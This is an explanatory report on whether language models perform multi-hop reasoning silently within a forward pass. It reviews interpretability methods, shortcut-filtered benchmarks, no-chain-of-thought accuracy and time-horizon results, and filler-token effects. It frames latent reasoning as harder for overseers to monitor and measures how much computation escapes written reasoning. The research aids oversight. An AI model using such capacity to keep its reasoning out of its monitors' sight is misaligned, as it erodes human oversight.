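# Latent multi-step reasoning in language models: are intermediate concepts computed before the answer is written?

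## What does it mean for a language model to reason before it writes?

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues with "8". A person would probably think of a spider first and then recall how many legs it has. But the word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, and the model writes nothing in between, so the text alone isn't enough to tell how the network arrived at the number. It may have computed something that stands for "spider" and used that to look up the number of legs. Or it may have learned a direct link between spinning webs and the number eight from its training text, in which case it would not need the intermediate step.

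Researchers call it latent reasoning when a network combines facts or operations internally, without writing the steps as text. They disagree about how, and how often, language models do this. Latent reasoning matters for oversight because it is less visible and harder to monitor, as Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* It also matters for correcting models. If a network stores the leg count of web-spinners separately from its facts about spiders, editing those facts does not change the stored leg count. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) raise this concern in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* The spider prompt comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026.

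### One prompt, followed through the network

A program first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. This prompt has about eleven, one for each word. The network then looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers, in a table. Each vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). At this stage the vector for "webs" encodes little more than the word itself.

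The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information from one token position to another, and a feedforward block (many papers write "MLP"), which transforms the information at each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector it works on. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out, each adds an update to it:

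vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feedforward output

The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues compare it to a communication channel, because every layer reads from it and adds to it but the stream itself does no processing. What one layer adds stays there until another layer removes it. Here, an activation is the vector at a given layer and token position. Some papers call it a "representation."

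Attention in these models uses only the current position and earlier ones. Each attention block has several heads, and each head assigns weights to these positions, then adds up information from them in proportion. In the spider prompt, the network therefore has no access to "spins webs" at the position of "legs" or "animal", because those words come later. The full description of the spider is first available at "webs", and it is still available at "is".

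Research on simpler questions suggests what might happen at those two positions. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, works through the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The network combines the two names at the token "Jordan", and feedforward layers then act much like a database lookup, adding what the model has stored about Jordan, including both basketball and Chicago. This happens before the words "the sport of" arrive. A later position then retrieves the relevant item. In the spider question, that item would be the spider itself or something already derived from it. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) gives that name to attention heads that carry an already resolved middle term to the position where the model produces the answer.

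After the last layer, the network multiplies the final vector at "is" by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and here "8" gets the highest. One run of the input through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one next token. To write more, the program appends that token to the text and runs the network again.

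### A question with two hops

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues write a fact as a relation applied to a thing, r(e). Their own example asks for the mother of the singer of "Superstition", with Stevie Wonder as the unstated middle term. In the spider prompt, e is "webs", r₁ is "the animal that spins", and r₂ is "the number of legs on":

r₁(webs) = spider

r₂(spider) = 8

r₂(r₁(webs)) = 8

Each step from one fact or concept to the next is a hop, and a two-hop question needs two in a row. The unstated item that links them, here the spider, is the intermediate concept; many papers call it the bridge entity. The notation requires each relation to return a single value, so where several would fit, the authors take the best known. (Some caterpillars spin webs too.)

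The formula describes the question but doesn't specify how the network answers it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Layer-Order Inversion* that a model might go through the relations one at a time, or it might encode the whole composition as a single relation that leads directly from webs to 8.

### Silent steps and written steps

If asked to think aloud, the same model could write that the animal is a spider and that spiders have eight legs before giving its answer. This written reasoning is called a chain of thought. Once the model has written "spider", the word becomes input to the first layer, leaving only the one-hop question of how many legs a spider has. Without the written step, the model would have to compute "spider" in a layer early enough for later layers to look up the number of legs.

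The number of layers is therefore a hard constraint on how many steps a model can compute in sequence. Within one forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones. A longer prompt gives the network more positions to compute at, but hardly any more sequential steps. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) gives a bound on the serial computation possible in a forward pass, which grows in proportion to the number of layers and only logarithmically with the number of tokens. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applies a related measure to openly available models. In most of them, the measure rises and falls with the number of layers, and newer models score only a little higher than those of a few years ago.

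Latent reasoning can also span several forward passes. While a model writes a long answer, each new pass can draw on activations at earlier positions, including content that the model has not put into words. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, its activations already contained "rabbit" and "habit" as candidate endings. Changing those activations changed how the line ended several tokens later, so the computation spanned several passes before its result appeared in the text. The spider question is a stricter test because "8" is the first token the model writes, so all the reasoning has to happen in the pass that produces it.

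A model can also combine the two kinds of reasoning, which *Physics of Language Models* (2026) calls orthogonal. If two models write the same number of steps, but one silently covers two hops per step and the other covers one, the first could in principle follow a chain of facts twice as long.

In this report, "reasoning" means that a network computes one result and uses it to compute another. The term implies nothing about whether the network has experiences. The paper with the spider prompt borrows ideas from a theory of consciousness but takes no position on subjective experience. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language companion to that paper, says the results leave open whether Claude feels anything.

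### Three accounts of the same answer

On the shortcut account, the model reaches the right answer without using the intermediate concept. Yang, Kassner and colleagues see a risk of this whenever a model could answer from only part of the question. They ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to work out the year, 1984, and then the host. But texts about Johansson often mention the United States, and "the country of" often precedes "United States" whoever the sentence is about, so a model that has learned either association can answer correctly without the year. The spider prompt has the same weakness, because texts that mention webs often mention eight legs.

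Nanda illustrates the parallel account with the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". "Champagne" might favour words associated with France, while "capital city" favours the names of capitals, and the two effects add up to favour "Paris". Information about France is involved, but no step takes France as its input. In the spider case, "spins webs" would favour words associated with spiders, "number of legs" would favour small numbers, and the two together would favour "8".

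The sequential account says that the network first identifies the spider and then uses it to find the number of legs. Liu and colleagues call this the hop-aligned circuit hypothesis and argue against it as a general explanation.

| Account | Accuracy | What is readable inside the model | Effect of replacing "spider" with "ant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | High where question and answer often occur together in training text, poor on new combinations | "Spider" may be missing, or present as a by-product | The answer stays "8" |
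| Parallel | Holds on new combinations if the separate associations jointly single out the answer | "Spider" and "8" emerge in no fixed order | The answer may move to "6", but replacing "8" with "6" directly works about as well at the same layers |
| Sequential | Extends to new combinations of stored facts, but fails if "spider" emerges too late for the next lookup | "Spider" emerges at lower layers than "8" | The answer moves to "6" if the change comes before the lookup of legs, at layers where replacing "8" directly does little |

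Accuracy on carefully chosen questions is good for exposing shortcuts but much less useful for distinguishing the parallel account from the sequential one, since both allow a model to answer questions it has never seen. Even successfully replacing the intermediate concept does not distinguish them, but evidence about timing does. Nanda argues that if France and Paris were both just expressions of Frenchness, as in the parallel account, replacing one should work about as well as replacing the other. If the network computes Paris from France, as in the sequential account, there should be a band of layers where it already uses France but has not yet computed Paris.

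The accounts are also compatible. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues expect a model's prediction to draw on several pathways at once, from shallow word association to real multi-hop reasoning. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Lindsey and colleagues report both a pathway through Texas to Austin and a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. For any one question, it therefore makes more sense to ask how much each pathway contributes than which one the model uses.

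### Why finding "spider" does not settle it

The intermediate concept "spider" is not hard to find inside a model. *J-Space* (2026) describes running the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" on Gemma-3-4B, an open model with 34 layers. A reading method called the Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, and at layer 25 the list shifted to words such as "legs" and "claws". The sequential account predicts this order, but the evidence is only correlational. It shows that a researcher can recover the word from the activation, but not whether any later layer uses it.

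*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network small enough to check by hand. It adds three numbers, i, j and k, and has three internal units that hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. The network therefore doesn't use i + j to produce its answer, even though finding that sum in a unit could suggest that it adds i and j first and then k. With inputs 2, 3 and 4, changing the first unit from 5 to 50 leaves the answer at 9.

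Large networks can also contain information that doesn't affect their output. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, an older language model from Google. They trained a simple classifier (a probe) to tell from BERT's activations whether a word begins a phrase. It was right 85% of the time, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. When they removed that information from the activations, BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0% to 94.2%, so its predictions didn't depend on the information at that point in the network. Removing detailed part-of-speech information, which a probe could read about as well (89.5%), reduced word prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%. For two-hop questions, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier analyses in which models retrieved the right intermediate concept but their higher layers often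 failed to use it.

An intervention avoids this problem by changing the activation, running the rest of the forward pass, and looking at the output. Anthropic compares an activation that only records a result computed elsewhere to a scoreboard, because altering it does not alter the game. Crude interventions can mislead too, because almost any damage to a network makes it perform worse. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed an equal number of random directions, which cut accuracy to 56% in the part-of-speech case. Only the further fall to 12% is evidence about parts of speech.

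Replacing a concept is more informative than deleting it. According to the summary of earlier work in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), a good intervention changes one intended factor, leaves the rest as intact as possible, and tests a prediction about the direction of the change. Replacing "spider" with "ant" meets that standard fairly well. Under the sequential account, the model should then answer "6", as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, whereas a merely damaged network might give almost any answer. However, the vector for "ant" might itself carry a trace of "6", in which case the replacement would have inserted the answer as well as the animal.

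## Can a model reach the right answer without the intermediate concept?

A model can answer some two-hop questions correctly without identifying the intermediate concept. For example, it can name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands without identifying France, because its training text often mentions the tower and Paris together. In *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) contrast this with a question about the main language of the country where Machu Picchu stands, which they treat as a case of latent reasoning through Peru. They decoded activations at the two names into words. The examples they print for Machu Picchu begin with "Peru", while those for the Eiffel Tower include "Seine" and "Lyon" but not "France".

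### Kinds of shortcut

The Eiffel Tower shortcut depends on the question's subject and the answer appearing in the same texts. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) points out that a model relying on this association ignores the words that express the relation. It would be biased towards "Paris" even if the question asked for the largest port in the tower's country.

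A model can also ignore the subject of a question and answer from the wording alone. Suppose a test names a hundred landmarks and asks for the main language of the country each one is in. If forty are in English-speaking countries, a model that always answers "English" scores 40% without knowing where any of them are. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt guards against this by using question templates with so many possible answers that always choosing the most common one scores under 5%. The same limit applies to the intermediate concepts, because if nearly every question passed through the year 1984, a model could assume 1984 and do only the second hop.

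Sometimes part of the question reveals the answer. One of the tasks in Khandelwal and Pavlick's *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) goes from a product to its maker and then to the city where the maker has its headquarters. The Toyota Alphard, a van, is made by Toyota, which has its headquarters in Toyota, Japan, so a model can answer correctly by copying the first word of the van's name. Other names give weaker hints. A Polish-looking surname makes Warsaw a reasonable guess for the capital of someone's home country, even if the model knows nothing about the person.

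The fourth kind involves phrases so familiar that they work as names. Greenblatt's example asks for the day of the month on which the 17th US president was born. Texts introduce presidents by number so often that a network can treat "17th US president" as another name for Andrew Johnson. The question then takes one hop, from Johnson to the date, instead of two. The network still uses the intermediate concept, but it would be a mistake to conclude that it worked that concept out. The spider prompt from the previous section may be a similar case, since "the animal that spins webs" is almost a stock description of a spider.

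Yang, Sun and colleagues sorted questions into shortcuts and latent reasoning by rewording them and hiding parts of them, such as the subject or one of the relations. If a model still gave the right answer, they counted the question as a shortcut. They counted a question as latent reasoning only if none of these shortcuts worked, it had a single answer, and the model's chain of thought went through the expected intermediate concept. For Meta's Llama 2 7B, they found 1,878 shortcut questions and 328 latent reasoning questions. Across the eight models they tested, there were roughly four to seven times as many shortcut questions as latent reasoning questions.

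That ratio is not an estimate of how often models take shortcuts, because the latent reasoning group had stricter criteria and more than half of the 4,728 questions for Llama 2 7B fell into neither group. A model that can answer with the subject hidden may also work differently when it sees the whole question.

### Knowing both facts and still failing

Shortcuts produce right answers without the intermediate step, but a model can also know both facts and still get the combined question wrong. Press and colleagues documented this in 2022 by asking models from the GPT-3 family two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts, and called it the compositionality gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick extend that work to newer models. They plot the gap as the share of combined questions a model gets wrong, counting only those for which it gets each hop right.

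The gap fell from 72% for a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 39% for one with 405 billion on four kinds of task, including finding the birth year of a book's author and the capital of the country where a park lies. The improvement flattened out as the models grew, and Khandelwal and Pavlick found none between the version with 70 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned one with 405 billion. Across the full list of tasks, the share of examples where a 3-billion-parameter model solved every hop did not correlate with the share where it also solved the combination.

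*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes three small open models that answered nearly every single-hop question taken from 20 two-hop chains. They got only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions right in the first phrasing. Their wrong answers were typically the intermediate concept, for example "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. This error suggests that the first hop worked and the second didn't.

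The compositionality gap has a serious weakness as a measure of latent reasoning, because it counts every right answer as a successful combination of two facts. That includes answering "Paris" to a question about the Eiffel Tower, which a model could do just by associating the two names. If the gap shrinks as models grow, the larger models may be better at combining facts, or they may have memorised more pairs of subjects and answers.

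### A test without the known shortcuts

Yang, Kassner and colleagues built the SOCRATES ("shortcut-free latent reasoning") dataset to separate these possibilities. They removed every question whose subject and answer might have appeared together during training, which would exclude the question about Scarlett Johansson and the Olympics. They also selected the relations and facts carefully, and removed questions that a model could answer by guessing or by matching part of a name.

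Their measure, latent composability, is the share of two-hop questions that a model answers correctly among those for which it knows both single facts. The model has to answer without first writing the intermediate concept. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and a model knows both facts for 400 of them. If it answers 100 of those 400 correctly in their combined form, then

latent composability = 100 / 400 = 25%

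Suppose the model also gets 30 of the other 600 questions right. Those 30 don't count, because the model lacks at least one of the facts and probably guessed. On the same questions, the compositionality gap would be 75%. SOCRATES mainly adds filtering to the older measure.

The best models reached 80% latent composability when the intermediate concept was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. The country result is good evidence that they could combine facts without writing out the intermediate step or relying on the shortcuts that the filters remove, but the year result means they could not do this with just any two facts they knew. These models date from 2024, and newer ones can do much more. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026) reports correct answers to some questions with four or five hops and no written reasoning.

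Yang, Kassner and colleagues also found that the models did significantly better with chain of thought than when they answered silently. Lack of knowledge can't explain the difference, because latent composability only includes questions for which the model knows both facts. Once the model has written "1984", only the second hop is left. Khandelwal and Pavlick found a similar pattern in models trained to reason in writing. The compositionality gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation. For two DeepSeek models the difference was smaller, 41% against 31%, so written reasoning doesn't always close the gap.

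According to Yang, Kassner and colleagues, models develop the ability to combine facts silently during pretraining, the long first phase of training in which a model learns to predict text. They therefore don't need later training on questions and answers to develop it, but pretraining doesn't produce it reliably. *Physics of Language Models* reports a test on models that had only been through pretraining. Each prompt states the birth years of three people, says that each of three others was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asks for the birth year of one of the second three. The prompt contains all the facts, so links memorised in training are little help, and guessing among the three years is right 33.3% of the time.

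Even standard attention-based models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached only about 50%, which a model could match by ruling out one wrong year and guessing among the rest. Every smaller model stayed within 5 points of guessing, although all of them scored at least 99.1% when the prompt gave the person's birth year directly. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the larger models' advantage. The paper concludes that benchmark comparisons among models like these probably involve almost no two-hop reasoning, whatever the benchmarks are meant to test. This is compatible with the 80% in SOCRATES, which the best models of its time reached on facts they had learned in training.

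### Why might countries be easier than years?

Yang, Kassner and colleagues found that models formed a readable version of the intermediate concept in their activations more often for the kinds of question with higher latent composability. Part of the difficulty with years may therefore lie in the first hop. The model can give Johansson's birth year when asked for it directly, but when the question is about the Olympics, it may not form "1984" at all, or may form it too late to use. This evidence is only a correlation, and it doesn't explain why the first hop would be harder for years.

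The way people write about countries and years may partly explain this. Many sentences are about a country and give its capital, language or currency. A year is more often a detail in a sentence about something else, so a model gets more practice producing "1984" than using it to recall other facts. Experiments with invented facts suggest that such practice matters. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models on made-up biographies. The models could combine facts only about people who had already appeared in combined statements during pretraining.

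Whether the two facts appear in the same document can't be the whole explanation. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models failed completely to combine invented facts learned from separate documents. But the best models answered most of the country questions in SOCRATES, where the subject and answer also don't appear in the same document if the filters work. Something about countries, or how thoroughly models learn facts about them, seems to make up for the separation.

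A model may also have learned a fact in a form it can't use for a second step. Zhang (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, found that models are biased towards learning which words occur together instead of the factual link between them. Learning word co-occurrence is enough for simple questions but generalises poorly to other reasoning. If models tend to store birth years this way, they would pass the check on single facts and then fail the combined question. Zhang's experiments taught models new facts, so applying the results to SOCRATES is a guess.

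The 80% for countries might also include some answers that didn't depend on a proper first hop. A surname or place name can suggest a country, as in the Warsaw example, and the same hint favours that country's capital and language. A person's name doesn't suggest a year such as 1984, and a close guess doesn't help either, since 1985 had no Summer Olympics. To the extent that such hints survived the filters, the gap between the two figures overstates the difference in reasoning.

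Models can overcome the difficulty with years. Recent models answer a fair share of Greenblatt's questions, many of which go through a year, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. In these questions, though, the model gets the year by addition and doesn't have to recall when someone was born.

### When the documents are supplied

Many benchmarks avoid the problem of what a model remembers by supplying documents with each question. The questions are meant to require facts from several passages. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) checked whether models need all of those passages. They first gave a model the complete documents, then removed the evidence for one step at a time and asked the same question again.

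The Behavioral Necessity Rate is the average share of supporting passages whose removal makes a model lose the right answer, counting only questions it answered correctly with the complete documents. A question with two supporting passages scores 50% if the model fails without one of them but still succeeds without the other. If every passage were necessary, the rate would be 100%. On three widely used benchmarks, the average for three recent models was between 16.6% and 27.4%. On one of them, HotpotQA, the models' accuracy fell only from 81.2% to 69.7% when a piece of the required evidence was missing. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text made almost no difference.

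A model can answer a question designed to take several steps without being given the evidence for all of them, but this doesn't show that it skipped a step. If the missing passage said that Machu Picchu is in Peru, a model that already knew this could recall the fact and then take the second hop as intended.

Tao and colleagues then rebuilt the questions, replacing the real people and things with invented ones and adding complete false trails. In one example, Evan Hale's son wrote a manuscript displayed at one museum, and his nephew wrote another displayed at a different museum. A model can no longer find the answer by looking for the only museum in the documents. It has to work out which manuscript the question is about. For 790 questions from the benchmark MuSiQue, the rate rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, and the models still answered between 68.5% and 83.5% of the rebuilt questions correctly.

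A smaller comparison of 73 questions separates the effects of the two changes. Rewriting the questions and evidence around invented names raised the rate from 23.3% to 57.9%, and adding the false trails raised it to 91.3%. The first increase suggests that models had often filled gaps from memory, and the second suggests that they had used surface clues.

Merely making shortcuts harder had much less effect. Tao and colleagues also tested two earlier datasets whose designers had added misleading material for this purpose, and the rate on those was still below 50%.

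The audit uses questions with supplied documents, a different task from the silent recall in SOCRATES. Tao and colleagues also caution that their rate does not show whether a model used a given step internally. Even a rate of 100% would show only that the model needed the evidence, not whether the network worked through the facts in order.

### How far can the filters be trusted?

Invented names can't be used to test what models learned in training, because a model has no stored facts about invented people. SOCRATES has to use real facts, so its main filter depends on knowing which names appeared together in the training text. Researchers can only estimate this for models whose developers keep that text secret. Karmim and colleagues go further and say that the cause of failures in such models can't be diagnosed.

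It is also hard to recover this information from the model itself. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) used a model's internals to predict how often words had occurred in its training data, counting an estimate as correct if it was within a factor of ten. The predictions had some success for how often an answer occurred overall. They were only marginally better than a simple baseline for how often a subject and an answer occurred together, which is what a filter like the one in SOCRATES needs. Some of the pairs behind the 80% could therefore have appeared together in text that the filter didn't cover.

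Even a perfect filter would not prove that a model takes the steps in order. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) describes how a one-layer network can answer two-hop questions it never saw in training. Training on the single hops alone is not enough, so the training data also include a "zero-hop" task, similar to copying or restating text. The network had no direct link between question and answer to memorise, yet the paper classes its solution as a shortcut, distinct from step-by-step reasoning.

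The filters can also make models look worse than they are. Famous people and places appear alongside many other names, so a strict filter is likely to remove many questions about them and keep the more obscure ones. A model may know an obscure fact well enough to answer a direct question, but not well enough to use it partway through another computation. The filter also removes any question the model could have answered through a shortcut, even if the model would have used the intermediate concept.

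It is hard to say how much this matters. When Greenblatt switched to better-known facts, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. The 5% for years in SOCRATES may therefore be too low for more familiar subjects. Simply restoring the famous subjects would not give a better estimate, because it would also restore many of the shortcuts.

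## How many steps can models take without writing them down?

SOCRATES stops at two hops, but Greenblatt's questions go up to four. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* requires a model to answer immediately and marks it wrong if it writes anything before the answer, apart from stock openings such as "the answer is". Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and GPT-4, released in 2023, got 9.7% and 3.9%. On four hops, every model was at or near chance. Newer models have since superseded all of these.

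### A question with three hops

Each of Greenblatt's questions starts from a fact that gives a whole number, such as an element's atomic number, the age at which someone died, or a US state's number of seats in the House of Representatives. A template then uses the number to pick out something else, such as the state that joined the union in that position, the element with that atomic number, or the winner of an Oscar or a Nobel Prize in the year 1900 plus the number. Other templates go from a state to its motto, flower or number of counties, and from a prizewinner to their birth year or the day of the month they were born. No question uses the same type of template twice, which rules out loops such as asking for the element whose atomic number is the atomic number of oxygen.

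One question that Gemini 3 Pro got right asks for the state flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals the age at which Alexander Pushkin died:

age at death (Pushkin) = 37

state number (37) = Nebraska

state flower (Nebraska) = goldenrod

It is hard to imagine a text that links Pushkin to goldenrod, so a memorised association is unlikely.

Missing knowledge explains very few of the failures on this dataset. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, and 96.8% of the combined questions when it could reason in writing. If combining facts silently added no errors, a model that gets each hop right 99.7% of the time would answer about 99% of three-hop questions correctly.

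Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell by a little over 40% in relative terms from two-hop to three-hop questions. With the same relative drop at the fourth hop, it would have answered about 19% of the four-hop questions correctly, well above chance. One would expect a sudden collapse if the network ran out of layers. The four-hop questions may also just be harder, because they need another number in the middle of the chain, usually an obscure one such as an actor's day of birth or the number of counties in a state.

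The Gemini 3 Pro scores may be inaccurate because the model has no setting that turns off its written reasoning. Greenblatt instead supplied the opening of each reply through a service called OpenRouter and marked a response wrong if any reasoning came back with it. This unusual format may have lowered the scores. The model may also have sometimes reasoned in writing without OpenRouter returning the reasoning, which would make the scores too high. Greenblatt puts the chance of a significant overestimate at a bit under 10%. Gemini did badly on four-hop questions, where written reasoning should have helped a great deal, which suggests that it wasn't reasoning in writing. Greenblatt also capped replies at 20 tokens, which leaves little room to reason, and raising the cap made little difference.

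Progress wasn't steady, since Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. One reader of the post pointed out that Opus 4.5 costs a third as much and might be a smaller model.

### Models released in 2026

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can do much more without written reasoning. As the previous section mentioned, it has answered some questions with four or five hops this way. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra can do a much wider range of tasks with its reasoning turned off than earlier models could, even when a task demands an immediate numeric answer.

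The card includes a measurement by the UK AI Security Institute of Astra's time horizon on competition mathematics, which is how long humans take to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. Without writing any reasoning, Astra had a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be inflated, because the model may have seen some of the problems in training.

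Even with that warning, the jump is larger than earlier progress would suggest. In December 2025, Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 3.5 minutes and found that the horizon had been doubling every nine months. At that pace, reaching 31 minutes would have taken more than two years. The two figures come from different tests, though, and Greenblatt relied on Opus 4.5's own estimates of how long each problem would take a person.

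*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers 37 benchmarks, including puzzles, coding and science questions, and gives a similar estimate, probably 15 to 40 minutes. Its authors had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028. The new estimate depends heavily on an assumption about how Astra would do on harder tasks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so the tests had too few hard problems to show where it starts to fail. The short-answer tests alone gave a horizon of 150 minutes. The authors then added ten hypothetical benchmarks with tasks that would take a person between 2 and 96 hours, assumed that Astra would fail all of them, and got about 19 minutes.

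A time horizon can't be converted into a number of hops. Someone who knows the facts can answer the Pushkin question in seconds, but most models couldn't a year ago. Time horizons also vary widely with the kind of problem. Sixteen of the benchmarks allowed separate estimates for Astra, which ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in an AI agent's actions, with a median of two or three minutes. Astra solved 31% of the sudoku puzzles and 15% of the KenKens. In both puzzles, each number a solver fills in narrows the choices for the next, so they plausibly need more steps in a row than a single pass allows.

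### Answering through the choice of language

These tests have to stop the model from reasoning in writing, which was difficult with Gemini. *Beyond Chains of Thought* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2025) uses questions where the model cannot write out its reasoning before answering. One of its 4,000 items tells the model to respond in German if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5 and in English if it is smaller, then sets an unrelated task, such as a general knowledge question. The language of the reply shows which sum the model judged to be greater, so the model has to compare them before it starts writing. Together, the items cover eight types of reasoning, including reasoning about cause and effect, time, and what another person will believe.

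The best of the 18 models, GPT-4.5, chose the right language 74.7% of the time, compared with 21.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 11.5% for Llama 4 Scout. These models all date from early 2025 or before.

The correct language in the main test was never English, so a model could have scored well by switching languages whenever the prompt named a second one. To check for this, Hagendorff and Fabi reversed 800 items so that English was correct. The models averaged 86.5% on those items, which makes such a habit unlikely. However, a model that always answered in English would have got every reversed item right, so a high score on those items is evidence of reasoning only if the model also does well on the main test.

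Another experiment, with increasingly large sums, is less convincing. Each item gives a total and tells the model to reply in English if it is right and in another language if it is wrong. Every total is wrong, so the other language is always the correct choice. The totals are also about 20% off, so a model that does check them needs only a rough estimate. GPT-4.5 averaged 95.4%, but the much weaker GPT-4o mini also reached 85.8%, and Hagendorff and Fabi suspect that it used a rule of thumb. They acknowledge that they can't reliably tell when a model switches from reasoning to a rule of thumb.

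Most of the items require one judgement and then a choice of language, so the benchmark is a better test of how many kinds of judgement a model can make without writing them down than of how many steps it can chain together.

### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Greenblatt's scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 include the benefit of filler tokens, which are extra tokens without relevant content. The prompt includes a count from 1 to 300 after the question, before the model answers. The count raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two hops and from 18% to 34% on three. It raised Opus 4's accuracy from 17% to 31% on two hops, but only from 5% to 7% on three.

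The count is part of the prompt, so none of the model's own output is fed back to it before it answers. The model can process the question and the filler in one forward pass, and the filler gives it 300 extra positions for computation before the answer.

Older models couldn't use the extra computation that filler tokens provide, according to the history in *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026). Lanham and colleagues (2023) replaced written reasoning with rows of dots and found no benefit. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) then showed that small networks could learn to use filler, but only if they were trained on written reasoning for the specific task, with steps that could run in parallel. Recent models benefit without this training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt reports that filler raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition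 problems from 45% to 51%.

Filler still helps GPT-6 Astra, but not on every task. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, 500 filler tokens added 12.4 points to its score of 77.1% on competition mathematics. On one set of numerical questions, just ten filler tokens lowered its score by 14.2 points.

Repeating the question several times works about as well as adding filler. On questions that ask for the sum of two numerical facts, five copies raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 64.7% to 84.7% when the prompt contained no worked examples. With ten worked examples, five copies gave almost the same accuracy (85.7%). Greenblatt doesn't know why repeating the question can substitute for examples.

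Models can attend only to the current and earlier tokens, which may explain part of the benefit of repeating the prompt. In the spider prompt, "legs" comes before "webs", so the network can combine the two at "legs" only in the second copy, after "webs" has appeared in the first.

### What the network computes at the filler positions

Brauer and colleagues looked inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, while they processed filler. One task was to add the atomic numbers of two elements, such as tungsten and carbon (74 + 6 = 80). Filler raised accuracy on such sums from 27% to 36% for Kimi K2, but only from 21% to 24% for DeepSeek V3. DeepSeek V3 gained far more on a system of equations in which each value depends on the one before, going from 31% to 61%. On a simpler task, adding a given number to one recalled fact, three kinds of filler (dots, counting and the alphabet) worked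 about equally well. Scrambled sequences helped less, and filler placed before the question didn't help.

They used the logit lens to see what the filler positions contained. This method applies the model's output step to an earlier layer's activation to show which words that activation favours. For sums of two facts, the first number was readable at the first few filler positions and the second number further along. When the model answered correctly, the total appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were still readable but the total was missing, so these errors seem to come from the addition and not from recalling the facts.

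Brauer and colleagues also developed a method that, unlike this reading, does not require knowing which numbers to look for. It collects the words that the logit lens ranks highest across all the filler positions and gives the top 50 to a second language model, which guesses what the first model was computing. The better of two guessing models recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of correctly answered questions, depending on the task and the model.

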